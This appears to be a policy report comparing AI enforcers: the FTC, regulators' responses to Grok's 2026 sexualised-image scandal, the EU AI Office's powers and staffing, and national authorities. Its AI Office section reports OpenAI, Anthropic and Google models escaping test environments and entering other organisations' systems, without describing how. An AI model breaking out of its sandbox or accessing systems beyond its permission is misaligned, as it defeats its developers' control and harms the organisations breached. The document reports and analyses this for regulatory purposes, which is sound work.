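A general-purpose enforcer can start early because its law already covers new products. The FTC brought the Rite Aid case before the AI Act became law, and it had settled with several sellers of AI products by the time Europe's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The FTC also has lawyers with years of experience in false advertising and data security, whom a new office has to recruit. This helps most when the offence is a familiar one, such as lying about what a product does.

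The same flexibility makes enforcement less predictable. The FTC can drop a type of case when its leadership changes, as it did with Rytr, and it also needs staff for robocalls, ticket prices and mergers. The disadvantage is greatest where investigators need to examine the technology. They can judge a claim of 98 percent accuracy with an outside test, but they have to understand a company's records, and know which ones to ask for, to judge whether an AI laboratory contained its models properly. The FTC can obtain the documents with a 50-page demand, but it would then need engineers to read them, and its Office of Technology had planned to hire about 12 people for work across the whole economy.

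## The Grok images of 2026: one harm before several enforcers

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, some of them children, into sexualised images. The European Commission and authorities in Australia, Britain, Ireland, France, California, Indonesia and Malaysia responded. These bodies' records are usually hard to compare because they work on different harms, but here they all dealt with the same product and the same two companies, X and Grok's developer xAI.

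### Three million images and 21 complaints

The most widely cited count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, which estimated on 22 January 2026 that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of children, less than 1 percent of the total. Sexualised images are not always illegal. Many of the edits put people in revealing clothing, and countries differ on when such a picture of an adult breaks the law.

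Almost none of this appeared in regulators' complaint figures. eSafety received three complaints about intimate images made with Grok between 2 and 6 January. Two of the images were gone by the time staff looked, and X removed the third after an alert. eSafety's illegal content team received another 18 complaints about Grok between 26 November and 15 January. Where the complainant supplied a link, staff found nothing that met the legal threshold.

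Both counts may be right. Australians make up only a fraction of X's users, many victims never learn that an image exists, and the legal test excludes much of what the CCDH counted. But a regulator that relied on complaints would have had little reason to treat Grok as urgent. eSafety opened its investigation of xAI partly because of reporting by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child safety charity. The charity had found dark web users who claimed to have made sexualised images of girls as young as 11 with Grok, according to The Sizzle's *eSafety demands Elon Musk's X explain anti-CSAM safeguards amid AI deepfake scandal*.

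Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. By comparison, eSafety's team for image-based abuse, which serves one country, had nine people.

### Who acted, and when

The table counts days from 24 December 2025 because Cyber Daily's *eSafety commissioner suggests action to be taken against Grok* (2026) dates Grok's new image-editing button to just before Christmas. "By" means the enforcer may have acted earlier.

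| Enforcer | First step (days) | Formal opening (days) | Binding measures and status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | 5 January (12) | 12 January (19) | Binding information requests the week after opening; no provisional notice by mid-October; case open |
| eSafety, Australia | 8 January (15) | xAI: by 19 January (26) | No finding on Grok reported |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | By mid-January (about 22) | None reported | Moved to suspend Grok |
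| California | 12–15 January (19–22) | 12–15 January (19–22) | No final outcome reported |
| European Commission | By 26 January (33) | 26 January (33) | Undecided on 3 December |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | By 3 February (41) | 3 February (41) | No decision reported |
| Data Protection Commission (DPC), Ireland | By February (39–66) | February (39–66) | No decision reported |
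| French prosecutors | By 21 March (87) | Part of a criminal inquiry into X | No judgment reported |

The online safety regulators made contact first, which gives some support to the claim that specialised bodies act faster, but specialisation sped up the initial response by a few days at most. Ofcom opened a formal investigation a week after its first message. California, which has no online safety regulator of this kind, opened its inquiry within about three days of Ofcom. The Commission, which has a specialised law for large platforms, took two weeks longer than Ofcom, and the data protection authorities took at least three weeks longer.

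It has made no visible difference to how quickly cases finish. More than eleven months after the images began to spread, none of these inquiries is known to have reached a final decision. On the day Ofcom opened its case, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that victims "will not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*). Nine months later, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on whether it had grounds for a provisional notice (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). By contrast, it fined the owner of the nudify site Undress.cc a little over six months after opening that case.

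This difference is due more to the target than to the type of regulator. Unlike the small nudify providers, X contests regulators' powers and can afford to keep doing so.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the quickest to act on the product itself, by suspending it. Suspension protects people at once, but it also cuts off lawful users. Under British law only a court can order such a block, and Ofcom (2026) said it was unlikely to ask for one routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. Ofcom usually defends its pace by saying that careful procedure makes decisions robust. That argument has some force when the company is one like X, but it doesn't explain why a regulator should need most of a year to reach even a provisional view, which the company could then contest.

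In 2024 the DPC got a faster result, in about a month, when it applied to court over Grok's training data. It has not reported a similar application over the images, and X had already changed Grok by February, which would have made it harder to argue that there was an emergency.

### When X changed Grok

In early January, X first restricted Grok on the social network. The Sizzle found no such restriction on the separate Grok website and app, which would go further than the version on X. On 15 January, X announced what Rintoul (*Australia’s internet regulator launches second probe into X*) describes as tighter controls on the built-in tool. The measures were meant to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

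The announcement came three days after Ofcom opened its case, within days of California's inquiry and one day before eSafety's deadline for X to answer a letter about child abuse material. Indonesia and Malaysia were suspending the chatbot. On 9 January, US senators had written to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, attributes the change to this mounting pressure. So many demands arrived in one week that nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

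The Commission, the ICO and the DPC all opened their cases after the change, so those cases cannot have been its immediate cause, although X may have expected them. Legal pressure may have mattered more than bad publicity. ICMEC Australia's *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI* (2026) describes the response as adjustments to safeguards and blocking in certain countries. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have had more reason to make the same change everywhere.

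The fix was incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still available on Grok's platform. This is better evidence of poor removal than of how many new images users were making.

A later change is easier to trace to a regulator. Ofcom found that some X accounts could open age-gated pornography without proving that the user was an adult. It told X, which fixed the fault immediately. In October Ofcom set aside the part of its case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding, because the fault appeared only under specific conditions and had no direct connection with the Grok reports. It kept the part about illegal content. Digital Policy Alert records that X also made public commitments to Ofcom in May about illegal hate and terrorist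 material. Ofcom obtained both the fix and the commitments within months by dealing directly with X, while the formal case on intimate images continued.

### Why each enforcer needed a different law

No law in force at the time directly prohibited a company from offering a tool that makes fake intimate images. The EU's ban on such tools did not apply until December 2026. Each enforcer therefore had to find a duty in its own law that covered part of what had happened.

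The Online Safety Act covers what users share with one another, so Ofcom's case concerns whether X assessed the risk of illegal images, limited their spread and took them down quickly. The Act largely does not cover one-to-one chatbots such as the separate Grok app, so there Ofcom could only ask whether xAI needed age checks for pornography. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February 2026, so police could not use the new offence for images of adults made at the turn of the year.

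The Commission relies on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 oblige X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services. The Commission has to show that X failed to consider what Grok might do, or failed to act on it, but does not have to rule on three million pictures one by one.

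Part of that evidence is public. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X has published and found no mention of Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. To reach that conclusion, she had to work through the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, because a company could argue that a chatbot developed by a separate firm is a separate service. If she is right, the missing assessment should be one of the easier breaches to prove, which makes the Commission's ten months without a decision harder to excuse.

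The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows that the Commission at the same time widened an older case against X, open since December 2023, about the systems that choose which posts users see. Combining the subjects may give a fuller picture of how the images spread, but it may also give X more to contest.

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so data protection authorities ask whether a company may use it in this way. The ICO is investigating X and xAI over both the development and the use of Grok. It can therefore examine the standalone chatbot, which Ofcom could not do for illegal images.

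French prosecutors can investigate motive, which matters little to the regulators. Vergnolle links to a March report in *Le Monde* that they suspect Elon Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. This is only a suspicion, and a criminal court would require much stronger proof than a regulator needs to show that a risk assessment was missing.

### eSafety and the wrong rulebook

eSafety had been concerned about X long before the Grok images. Its letter of 8 January, which appears in eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026), refers to five earlier letters since August 2024 about child abuse material on the network. eSafety wrote that it had not found such material as readily accessible on any other mainstream service. It had opened an investigation in October 2025, so in January it added a second one, into xAI, under a different standard.

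The first investigation depended on a standard for messaging services. Many social networks also offer private messages, so eSafety had drafted the standard to override the social media code and stop companies from choosing the rulebook they preferred. X went to court, arguing that the Online Safety Act puts each service in only one category. On 12 August 2026, in the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026), Justice Raper agreed, finding that X is a social media service and that the messaging standard does not apply to it.

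eSafety had by then spent ten months investigating X under a standard that did not cover it. The evidence may still be useful, because X remains subject to the social media code, as eSafety stressed after the ruling (Maguire and Sinha (2026), in *Australian court rules X not subject to online-safety standard*). The judgment did not concern xAI. It does give xAI a reason to ask which category a chatbot built into a social network belongs to.

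eSafety had also passed up an earlier chance to question xAI. When it sent transparency notices to four companion chatbot companies in October 2025, it left out Grok and ChatGPT. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026) explains that it generally considers four recipients appropriate, because a larger number delays the review. It also considers how many Australians use a service and what is already public about its safety. About two months before the images appeared, then, the size of a notice round helped to decide which chatbots had to answer questions.

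### What the regulators shared

The documents released by eSafety show how cooperation worked in the first days. On 9 January, Australian time, an Ofcom official emailed Inman Grant to ask what eSafety knew about Grok images on X, xAI's safeguards and how quickly X removed reported material. Ofcom had to decide its next steps by Monday and wanted only high-level information that eSafety could easily share. Inman Grant replied the same morning. A member of her enforcement staff then described the complaints eSafety had received, its existing investigation and its court cases with X. The staff member added that X removed child abuse material when eSafety notified it, and that the concern was whether X detected and deterred such material itself. Ofcom opened its investigation that Monday.

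This took little time or effort, and it gave Ofcom a history of X's conduct that would otherwise have taken weeks to assemble. It could not show the scale of the Grok images, because eSafety had only a handful of complaints. Ofcom said in the email that it might follow up with a more formal request. In Britain, Ofcom and the ICO were in close contact before the ICO opened its own case. No joint investigation by any of these bodies has been reported.

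Each authority therefore has to establish the same facts for itself. Ofcom demanded information under its own powers and planned an audit of X and Grok for February and March. eSafety sent questions to both companies. The regulators also have to decide separately whether Grok is part of X, and they have reached different answers. Ofcom investigates X but not the standalone chatbot, eSafety treats the two companies as falling under different rules, and the ICO investigates them together. A shared technical account of how Grok connects to X would have saved each body some work, though each would still have had to apply its own law.

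Overlap between regulators also made the response less dependent on any one of them. eSafety's defeat in August did not affect the British or European cases, and the ICO could examine what Ofcom had to leave out. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, by contrast, a single authority's delay can hold up a case for the whole EU.

Several open inquiries can look like strong enforcement even when no one is responsible for finishing first. Vergnolle argues that the Commission's case matters most, because hardly anyone disputes that child abuse images are illegal. If the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences here, she expects it to struggle with disinformation or addictive design, where the law is less clear. She also notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. She advocates vigorous enforcement, but the case is a fair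 test of the Commission, which has had the main documents since before it opened the case.

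## The European AI Office

The European Commission's case over Grok relies on the EU's law on online platforms. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had separate powers under the AI Act over the models behind such chatbots, and it exercises them through the AI Office. The office is part of the Commission so, unlike data protection authorities, it is not independent of the executive. The Commission itself takes the formal decisions and imposes the fines.

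### What the office supervises

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the AI Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents among the European Commission's examples of these risks. Under Commission guidance, the same rules cover AI agents.

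These duties have applied since August 2025, but for a year the office could only ask companies to cooperate. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a Code of Practice guided voluntary compliance during that year. The code, which the office developed earlier with providers and others, is a set of commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

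National authorities supervise most other AI systems. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the rules for high-risk systems and widen the office's remit. The office would become the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. Grok seems to fit both descriptions. Christoph warned that the change would add to the workload of an already understaffed office.

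### From a request to a fine

The office can demand documents and information from any provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to comply, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That percentage is below the GDPR's 4 percent, but the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. A provider that ignores a request or refuses access also risks a fine.

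The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how a case proceeds. To evaluate a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it needs and the deadline. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, and make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Ofcom's planned audit of X and Grok was much more limited, because its researchers were to use their own accounts and devices.

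The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, but a strict approach would exclude many of the people who know how to do this work, because companies often arrange outside tests of their own models.

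In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that a breach appears likely. The head of Ofcom's online safety work has asked Parliament to consider giving Ofcom an interim power too.

If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving these findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents, provided they do not share them. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The Commission then fines the provider or closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen a closed case if the provider supplied misleading information or broke a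 binding commitment, or if the risks of the model change significantly.

The Commission has no deadline for reaching a decision, except that it must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and the period stops running while a case is before the EU Court of Justice. The new rules for cross-border GDPR cases will normally give the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision. Without such a limit, the speed of the AI Office's cases will depend on its staff and the priority the Commission gives those cases.

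### Staff, advisers and tip-offs

In July 2026 the office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has pressed the Commission to use its powers early, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil made the increase sound more certain than it was by describing the proposed posts as a new team that would begin monitoring companies.

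The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. Christoph cites the figure without the calculation behind it, so it is safer to read it as an informed judgement than as a measured need. Even if all 38 new posts went to the two teams, they would have 110 people, well short of 160, and some of those would probably work on other parts of the Act.

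Ofcom has about 450 to 550 people working on online safety, but it has to cover more than 100,000 services. The AI Office sent its first requests to just over 30 providers, about one for each member of its regulation and compliance team. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Its current staff could be enough to examine each of those companies closely, but they are less likely to be enough for several court cases at once. Large platforms' lawyers have already heavily outnumbered Ofcom's in court, and the AI Office would face companies of similar size.

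Technical expertise looks like the office's strongest point. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the AI safety unit, slightly more than in July. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test and evaluate models.

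The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, mostly academics, whom the European Commission appointed for renewable terms of 24 months. They advise the office on how to evaluate models and can alert it to systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and allows the office to demand information, evaluate a model and request measures. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call, which could save months in an urgent case. But panel members have other jobs, and Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models even smaller than the office's own team.

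The office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work in the industry and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool may prove the most useful, because an employee may be the office's only independent source on what happened in a company's own tests. No usage figures have appeared for any of the three.

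### The first four months

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI models leave a test environment and interact with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 31 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations' systems |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
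| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 18 September | Google discloses that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems |
| By 14 October | The AI Office sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal cases |

The August requests covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models in use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office was already asking about the weakness that the summer's incidents had exposed. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Commission separately contacted providers that had not published summaries of their training data.

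The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were narrower. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported them. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and used its formal powers. According to Stanciuc, it wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

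OpenAI's May incident shows how much the AI Office relies on companies to report incidents. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report that the AI Act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In July OpenAI informed the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already made it public before OpenAI's own public disclosure on the 21st (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Members of the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report (*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

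The requests about the incidents came within about ten weeks of the office's powers taking effect. If formal cases open in December, that will be four months after the powers took effect. The Commission took about as long to open its first case against X under the Digital Services Act, after the duties of the largest platforms began in August 2023. None of its early cases under that act led to a fine within the first year, so a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of 2027 would be quick by the Commission's standards.

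The office's effect on harm is still unknown. Google's disclosure came after the powers began, but the test may have taken place earlier, so the disclosure does not show that the powers failed to deter anyone.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 of the Act's preamble, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, repeats the exclusion for testing products before release and also exempts models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. The European Commission's public introduction, *Scope and objectives*, describes research and development before release as outside the law.

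Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. In his view, lawmakers did not foresee the problem, so the Commission cannot solve it by interpreting the Act.

An anonymous Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison supports having such a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. A company places a product on the market by supplying it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was supplying anything when its models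 broke out.

The Commission has better arguments if it considers each model separately. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release would not obviously cover Sol. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to an internal-only research model. The Commission's argument is therefore strongest for Sol, which seems to have played the smaller role.

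For the unreleased model, the Commission would have to show that the Act can cover a model used only internally. Apollo Research, which studies and tests frontier models, argues that the law can apply once a developer releases a system to its own staff. The law firm Weil advises that purely internal models are generally out of scope unless they are essential for providing a product or service or affect individuals' rights. A model that helps to build a company's next product might meet the first condition, and a break-in that exposes personal data might meet the second. OpenAI could reply that it kept the model solely for scientific research.

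A third approach focuses on the company's preparations. The Commission told Soares in September that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large training run. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. This is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce in the testing phase, unless the Commission means to examine only the earlier work on models that later reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation centred on the moment of sale.

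OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Their duties already applied, but the implementing regulation does not settle whether the Commission can fine a breach that ended before that date. This would not matter if the Commission could show that inadequate precautions continued afterwards.

Overall, the Act's text favours the companies on models that never left internal research and the Commission on models already on sale. If the Commission fines a company on the broader theory and loses, the court may rule only on the Act's scope and leave open whether the precautions were adequate, as the Rome court did with OpenAI's data protection fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that the Commission instead examine whether companies kept their commitments under the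 Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, and the Commission can check whether they did so without first deciding how to classify an escaped model.

### Dialogue or early penalties

A Commission official told Soares in July that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Act allows the office to start a structured dialogue before it requires any measures. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules.

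Dialogue has practical advantages for a small office. Companies know far more about their models than the regulator does, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided documents before anyone compelled them. In Ireland, the DPC obtained changes from Meta and others through talks, while its fines were still tied up in court. Binding commitments would be stronger than the promises AI companies made to the DPC in December, because the Commission can reopen a case if a company breaks its commitments.

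SaferAI and other organisations wrote to the Commission before August, asking it to use its powers with confidence. Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, called the requests for information a necessary first step but not enough on their own to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. His concern about backing has some basis, since President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law.

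The October requests support the critics on one point, because voluntary disclosure did not give the office enough information. They do not show that it should have gone straight to penalties, since it could hardly prove a breach without the documents. A fair test will be whether any dialogue over the summer's incidents ends in specific and binding commitments, since vague assurances would confirm the critics' fears.

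Binding commitments may also suit these cases better than the office's most severe power. Pandit points out that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. An order to withdraw a model also does nothing about one that was never on sale. A commitment to cut off internet access during risky tests, a measure Pandit thinks regulators could consider, could apply to every model the company tests afterwards.

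## A new agency or an existing one

Each member state chooses the national authorities that supervise most AI systems under the AI Act. A government can create an agency that works only on AI, as Spain did, or give the work to existing regulators.

### The national authorities

Each state must name a market surveillance authority to carry out supervision and a notifying authority to approve and monitor the organisations that certify some systems before sale. Both must be independent and have enough money, staff and technical resources.

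EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's list of national contact points, which should cover all 27 states, had eight entries in March 2026. In the latest full count, published by the Future of Life Institute and dated 17 June 2026, nine states had named both authorities, 12 had named one or had only plans, and six had named neither. Spain is in the middle group because the law naming its notifying authority was still a draft. Counting Spain, ten states had named a market surveillance authority more than ten months after the deadline. The number may have risen since, as Poland's lower house had just passed its law and a German bill was before parliament.

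Designating an authority is also weak evidence of its capacity. Hungary named its Minister for Enterprise Development as its market surveillance authority, although the Act requires the authority to be independent.

Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found that about two-thirds of 30 European countries divide enforcement among existing regulators, while eight give most of it to one body. The classification is debatable, because it puts the Netherlands among the eight even though a Dutch draft law from April 2026 divides supervision among ten authorities. The law firm CMS, using a wider definition that includes the many bodies that already check products, warns of fragmented regulation in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*.

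### The postponed high-risk rules

The main rules these authorities are meant to enforce, those on "high-risk" AI systems, do not yet apply. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or exam results, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The rules for sensitive decisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later.

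In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that would set new final dates of December 2027 for sensitive decisions and August 2028 for products. It argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply and that many states had not named their authorities. In April, four months before the original date, Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) still described the delay as conditional on the amendments being adopted.

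The case for the delay is reasonable, since an inspector cannot easily judge a product against unfinished standards. But the delay partly rewards governments for missing their own deadline, and it leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's main protections for longer. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had told makers of recruitment software to prepare for the rules in 2026. Companies that followed this advice spent money earlier than their competitors.

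The delay also makes the new authorities harder to judge. Until the high-risk rules apply, national enforcers can act mainly on the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, and on some duties to tell people they are dealing with AI. A short list of actions therefore does not prove that an authority is badly designed.

### The argument for a dedicated enforcer

There are three arguments for a new agency. People who can test AI systems are scarce, so a country should put them in one place instead of dividing them among a dozen regulators. A separate budget keeps managers from moving the money to other work. And a single accountable body can act without waiting for others to agree.

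There is an objection to each argument for a new agency. Sector regulators know the settings in which harm occurs. A medicines regulator, for example, understands how doctors use a diagnostic tool, which an AI engineer may not. New bodies take years to staff, so a government that wants quick enforcement should use inspectors it already employs. A new agency also does not replace the old ones, and companies can exploit disputes over who is in charge. X did this in Australia over the category of its service, and OpenAI did it in Italy over the GDPR's one-stop shop.

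The scarcity of experts is the most persuasive argument for a new enforcement agency, but it does not by itself justify one. A government could put its experts in one technical unit that serves every regulator and leave legal powers where they are. Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands have each tried a different arrangement.

| | Spain: AESIA | Ireland: AI Office of Ireland | Netherlands: algorithm unit of the AP |
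|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Statute of August 2023 | Act of July 2026 | In operation by late 2023 |
| Form | New agency attached to a ministry | New independent office that coordinates existing regulators | Department of the data protection authority |
| Staff | 35 in January 2026 | No figure announced | Part of the authority's staff |
| Budget | €5.0 million estimated for 2024 | No figure announced | Part of the authority's budget |
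| Work so far | Recruitment and advice; no fine reported | Appointment of a chief executive | Twice-yearly reports, chatbot test |

### Spain's agency

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) is the clearest example of how long it takes to build a new agency. The government approved its statute on 22 August 2023 (BOE 2023), almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. AESIA's initial action plan provided for 23 staff in the first year and 41 from 2024. The division that investigates breaches was to start with three people, including a secretary.

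The government put the agency in A Coruña, in the north-west of the country. The plan acknowledged that many of the first staff would have to move there and called for incentives. Its estimate for 2024 included about €281,000 for relocation, equal to a tenth of staff costs.

The agency got its first director in June 2024 (ESMARTCITY's *Ignasi Belda es nombrado director general* (2024)) and began on-site work in February 2025 (ESMARTCITY (2025)). A second director took over on 7 January 2026, well before the end of the first one's five-year term (BOE (2026)). That month the agency had 35 staff, 26 of them career civil servants and nine on temporary contracts (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Estadística del Personal al Servicio de las Administraciones Públicas* (2026)). It was supposed to have 41 two years earlier.

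This supports the objection that new bodies are slow to staff. But Spain started early, and by June 2026 it had a working agency, while six other states had not yet named an authority. A government that starts now will probably need two or three years to reach the same point, and by then even the postponed rules are due to apply.

Spain gives less support to the claim about budgets. The 2023 state budget, which became law before the agency existed, contained €5 million for supervising AI, and the agency expected to spend €1.4 million of it that year. Until parliament approves a budget for the agency itself, the ministry's budget covers its costs, and this temporary arrangement still applied in July 2025 (BOE, 2025). Although the agency has its own legal personality, a minister could still redirect all of its money then.

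The algorithm unit at the Dutch data protection authority (AP) does have to compete for staff with the authority's work on privacy complaints. The AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). Most concerned organisations that did not disclose what personal data they held or refused to delete it. But a legislature can protect funding for a task without creating an agency, as the US Congress did for the FTC's work on intimate images, so the wording of the budget law matters more than whether the enforcer is new.

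The agency's independence is also limited. Its president is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and most members of its governing council represent ministries. Yet under the plan, the agency issues binding reports on whether public bodies may keep using an AI system, which could mean overruling one of those ministries. Its equivalent reports on private companies are non-binding. Data protection authorities have less of this problem because they are independent of government.

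### Who acts first

AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026), but no fine had been reported by early December 2026. The agency has instead advised others, and in September it received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña as part of an EU project on implementing the Act (Código Cero, *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania*, 2026).

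In the same month, Spain's data protection authority warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen and assess CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). AESIA might have led on this case, since recruitment software is a standard example of a high-risk system, but the high-risk rules did not yet apply, whereas the GDPR had been in force for eight years. The established regulator was faster here because it had a law it could use, so the case is weak evidence about which body has the better staff.

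In Spain, once the high-risk rules apply, a company will answer to one authority about personal data and another about the AI system. The draft law also gives sector regulators a share of the supervision, so creating a dedicated agency does not leave companies with a single regulator to answer to.

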